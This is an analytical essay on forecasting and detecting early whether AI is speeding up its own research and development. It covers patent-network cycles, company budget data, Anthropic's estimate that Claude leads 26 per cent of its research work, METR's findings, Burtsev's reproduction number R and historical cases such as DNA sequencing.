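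Forecasters can also count a loop's effect twice. Until August, the AI Futures Project assumed in its model that AI was not yet noticeably speeding up its own development, so it treated current progress as the pace people would achieve alone and then added the expected effect of AI's help. Once AI was contributing to current progress, this made the forecast dates too early. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* corrects the mistake by first subtracting AI's estimated contribution, but any error in that estimate carries over into the forecast.

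## How to detect a strengthening loop early

Near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a small rise in a loop's strength can greatly change a long-range forecast while barely affecting the next two years of data. An analyst who waits for the trend to change will therefore detect the stronger loop late. Examining the links between technologies directly is better, but this is difficult for AI because companies keep most of the necessary data private.

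### Loops in patent records

Pichler and colleagues used patent citations to improve forecasts. In *Technology networks* (2017), Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues used patents to look for loops. They sorted inventions into 121 broad fields and, for each year from 1980 to 2011, worked out which fields each of more than 3,000 regions specialized in. Their method links dyes to medicines, for example, if regions that specialize in dyes are unusually likely to specialize in medicines a year later.

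With 121 fields there are 14,520 possible links. If each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing by accident, more than 700 false links would be expected. Napolitano and colleagues therefore compared the real data with 1,000 random networks for each pair of years. They also applied a statistical correction designed to keep false links to about 5 per cent of those they found.

They then looked for cycles, which are chains of links that lead from one field through others and back to the first. In the early 1980s, the fields in these cycles and the fields they fed were almost all in chemistry and accounted for about 10 per cent of patents. By 2010 this group contained about half of all fields, and in the last decade of the data it accounted for almost 80 per cent of patents. All the electrical fields had joined the cycles by the end of the data.

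For an analyst, the signal would be a new link showing that one technology has begun to help another that already helped it. But the method records only whether a link exists, not how strong it is, so a cycle it finds may be far too weak to sustain acceleration. A link can also appear because companies in a region are moving into a new business for unrelated reasons. Some of the cycles' apparent growth may also come from better data, since weak links are easier to detect when there are more patents.

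Patent data also arrive late. The 2014 edition of the database was reliable only up to 2011. A three-year delay matters little for historical research, but it is too long to detect the kind of change METR looked for when it compared Anthropic's progress over the past year with its progress before October 2025.

### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that outsiders could use to estimate the strength of the software loop. The most useful evidence would be a randomized trial measuring how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. The loop would pass their threshold if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by more than 15 per cent.

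An easier method is to use company accounts. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, an input that takes up 20 per cent of the budget should have an elasticity of about 0.2, because otherwise the company would gain by buying more or less of it. One such input is AI labour, the computing power that runs AI models while they do research.

Estimates from older models suggest that one more point on the index is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. If AI labour takes up 20 per cent of the budget, one more point raises research effort by 3 to 6 per cent. For that increase to reach the 15 per cent threshold, AI labour would have to take up at least half of the budget.

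That would be a simple warning sign, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this share. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in coding models' share of its research computing, but the current level can't be calculated from the rise alone. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it could now be anywhere from almost nothing to 100 per cent. The method could also overstate AI's contribution if companies are spending more on AI labour than it is worth.

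The same accounts would show whether progress is becoming harder. Suppose a company spends 30 per cent of its budget on staff, 60 per cent on computing for experiments and 10 per cent on AI labour. In one year its staff doubles, its experimental computing triples and its AI labour grows tenfold. If each input's logarithmic growth is weighted by its share of spending, total research effort triples. With shares of 20, 50 and 30 per cent instead, it grows fourfold. If software efficiency tripled over the same year, its elasticity with respect to research effort would be 1 in the first case and about 0.8 in the second, where the same gain took more effort. The estimated loop strength would still be higher in the second case, because AI labour's share of the budget is three times as large, and so is the estimated effect of better AI on research.

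Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would add little but doubling both would add a lot, experiments are a bottleneck. This survey would be far cheaper than randomly varying teams' staff and computing power, although managers may guess wrong.

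*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, some of which concern human oversight rather than speed. It describes three of the others as relatively easy to collect: the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and computing's share of research spending. All three can mislead. Computing's share may rise because experiments need more chips, even if AI does no research. The number of researchers may stay the same or grow as automation advances, because people become more valuable while some tasks still need them.

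Another proposal is software that records how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI would be good evidence of automation. But such software cannot record someone thinking about a problem on the way home, and a change in company priorities could also alter the figures.

Surveys are easier still, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Researchers may overrate a new tool at first and later take it for granted. They may also forget to mention a fully automated task because they no longer think of it as part of their job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

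Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report their most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that the figures might then be published as industry totals. Totals would hide differences between companies, but they would help detect a loop that runs through several companies.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

The best-known disclosure so far is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them.

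The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for AI working entirely alone. Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is a sign that automation is advancing quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, since people still have to supervise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at the company.

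The rapid rise may also exaggerate how abruptly Claude improved. Many tasks could have moved gradually towards level 4 and then passed it within a few months, much as aircraft improved for years before they could cross the Atlantic. Because Claude models did the rating, a bias in their judgement would affect the whole estimate. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

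Code counts are also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The gain is smaller if AI-written code is padded, as Buzzard expected AI-written proofs to be.

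In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic did not fully agree on whether a warning was due, even with access to internal data.

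OpenAI publishes similar measures, including how fast its researchers run experiments and how often people have to help an AI agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has said what values of these measures would lead it to limit automation.

### Changes of pace in AI capability

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. They can still show that something has changed. METR found that progress at Anthropic has been twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so even the low end means faster progress.

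A doubling in the pace of AI progress would be easy to detect. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, which together should add around 18 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At double that pace, the index would rise above its old trend by 1.5 points a month. If models typically score three points above or below the trend, the gap would reach six points, twice the usual scatter, in four months. A 10 per cent faster pace would take more than three years to open the same gap, so a loop that strengthens gradually could go unnoticed for years.

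Analysts can also raise false alarms by choosing the date of a change after seeing the data. If they ran independent tests on 20 dates, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. Tests of neighbouring dates share much of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent. Choosing the date in advance avoids the problem, as does waiting for new models to confirm the change.

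Faster growth in computing power can speed up AI progress without any help from AI researchers. If training computation began to grow eightfold a year instead of fivefold, the index would rise by about three more points a year, or about 17 per cent faster. An analyst would need to subtract this effect before looking for a loop. Outsiders can't do that for the closed models of 2026 because companies don't publish how much computation they used for training.

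According to The Next Web, METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, has been doubling about every four months, rather than every seven as before. That raises its annual growth from 3.3-fold to eightfold. A new training method could cause a single change like this. A strengthening loop should keep shortening the doubling time, so a further fall, for example to three months and then two, would be stronger evidence of one.

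METR's measure of how long a task AI models can handle may miss an acceleration just when the measure is most needed. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tests could measure. If later models improved even faster, their scores might appear to level off until METR wrote longer tasks.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to work out whether an outbreak will grow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

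R = a · χ / σ

Here a is the percentage by which one more unit of AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives reviewing, testing, training and release, and σ is the percentage by which further progress becomes harder. R plays the same role as loop strength and has the same threshold of one.

Suppose each extra unit of capability could make research 10 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives, and each unit also makes further progress 6 per cent harder. R is then 5/6, or 0.83. If better review raised the share that survives from 50 to 80 per cent, R would rise to 8/6, or 1.33. A company could therefore push the loop past the threshold of 1 by improving its procedures, even if its AI was no better.

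Fast progress alone is not evidence that R is above one. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers and chips bring improvements sooner but also use up the easy ones sooner. These effects cancel out, so R stays the same. A well-funded field can therefore move quickly even when R is below one, and slow progress in a poorly funded field doesn't rule out an R above one.

In Burtsev's simulations, a feedback loop speeds up AI progress even when R stays below one. Without feedback, AI takes 96 years to get 80 per cent of the way to the limit of the current approach. With feedback too weak to bring R to one, it takes 74 years. With stronger feedback, it takes 25 years, as R rises slightly above one for a while and then falls back because progress becomes harder. These numbers depend on assumptions chosen for illustration and are not forecasts.

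The lag also limits how fast an improvement can grow. Suppose a discovery puts AI slightly ahead of its expected path. However fast research goes, the growth rate of that lead cannot exceed

ln(R) / lag

With an R of 1.2 and a lag of six months, the lead grows at a rate of 0.182/0.5, or 0.36 a year, and doubles in about 1.9 years. With a lag of three years, doubling takes about 11 years. It also takes longer at ordinary research speeds. If software efficiency triples each year and has a beta of 1, the lead takes about five years to double even with the six-month lag. So without measurements of R itself, an analyst could wait years for clear evidence that it was above one.

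Measuring one company may not be enough to detect a strengthening loop. Two AI companies might each retain 70 per cent of an improvement's effect from one round to the next and pass on 40 per cent to the other through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. An improvement worth 10 at one company would then become 7 there and 4 at the other, a total of 11, and the total would rise to 12.1 in the next round. The two companies together would have an R of 1.1, even though each has an R of only 0.7 on its own. Burtsev obtains the same kind of result for larger networks from the largest eigenvalue of a table of how much each group helps every other.

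Nobody has measured a, χ or σ well, and errors in them combine. If the estimates of the returned gain and the growing difficulty could each be off by 20 per cent, an estimated R of 1 could correspond to a true value anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5. The direction of change in R may be easier to establish. If a company used the same method for several generations of models, a steady rise in R would be informative even if its exact value remained uncertain.

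### DNA sequencing before 2008

None of these methods would have given an analyst in mid-2007 much warning of the coming collapse in sequencing costs. With a three-year delay, reliable patent data would have ended around 2004, before the first second-generation machines went on sale. Patent fields are also very broad, and the one that covers DNA sequencing includes beer, wine and vinegar.

Sequencing did almost nothing for computers, so an analyst who measured the links would have estimated both the loop strength and R at close to zero. The analyst would have correctly concluded that no loop was about to cause an acceleration, but would still have missed the 21-fold fall in cost.

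Costs had been falling more slowly since 2004, so a test for a change of pace would, if anything, have suggested a slowdown.

Companies had been selling the new machines since 2005, and forecasters could have learned more by calculating what the machines would cost to run at full capacity than from any extrapolation. Detecting jumps that come from new inventions requires this kind of monitoring, whether or not the technology is part of a loop.

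By 2009 the greater danger was a false alarm. Sequencing costs had clearly broken from their earlier trend, and sequencing was well known to rely on computers, so an analyst could easily have concluded that the two technologies had begun to accelerate each other. Checking whether sequencing was also speeding up progress in computing would have prevented that mistake.

### AI chips now

We can learn little new about chips and AI from patents. Computers and chips have helped each other since the 1960s, so we would already expect a cycle between their fields, and the method can't show whether that cycle has become stronger.

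The price trend could cause a false alarm, because the doubling of AI chips' price-performance after the middle of 2024 looks like a change of pace. The doubling came from a new generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell, and the timing of purchases. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, so its engineers must have done most of the design before language models could help much.

The direct link is more informative. OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño suggested that a 1 per cent rise in training computation improved chips by 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, while the hardware loop would need about 0.2 per cent. One chip can't show a trend, so we would need to repeat the estimate for later generations. If the estimate rose several-fold with each generation, the technological link would be strengthening quickly, even if prices hadn't yet responded.

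Prices would respond slowly. If the lag were 41 months, the length of Jalapeño's full cycle, and R were 1.2, an improvement's effect would take at least about 13 years to double. Estimating R would also require data from several companies, because chip designers, software suppliers and factories belong to different ones.

### Indicators to watch

This ranking favours indicators that should change before the overall trend does and that have few other explanations.

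| Rank | Indicator | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trials of newer and older models in real AI research | One more point on the capability index raises research effort by over 15 per cent |
| 2 | AI labour's share of research budgets | More than half, at companies that spend carefully |
| 3 | AI's improvements that reach the next model | A growing fraction, with a shorter lag, over several generations |
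| 4 | Similar chips designed with and without AI | A 1 per cent rise in training computation improves chips by 0.2 per cent or more |
| 5 | Capability index, adjusted for training computation | Faster progress at several companies, confirmed by later models |
| 6 | Work led by AI, code counts and staff surveys | A rise that matches measured gains in research output |
| 7 | Patent networks | A lasting return link where help used to flow only one way |
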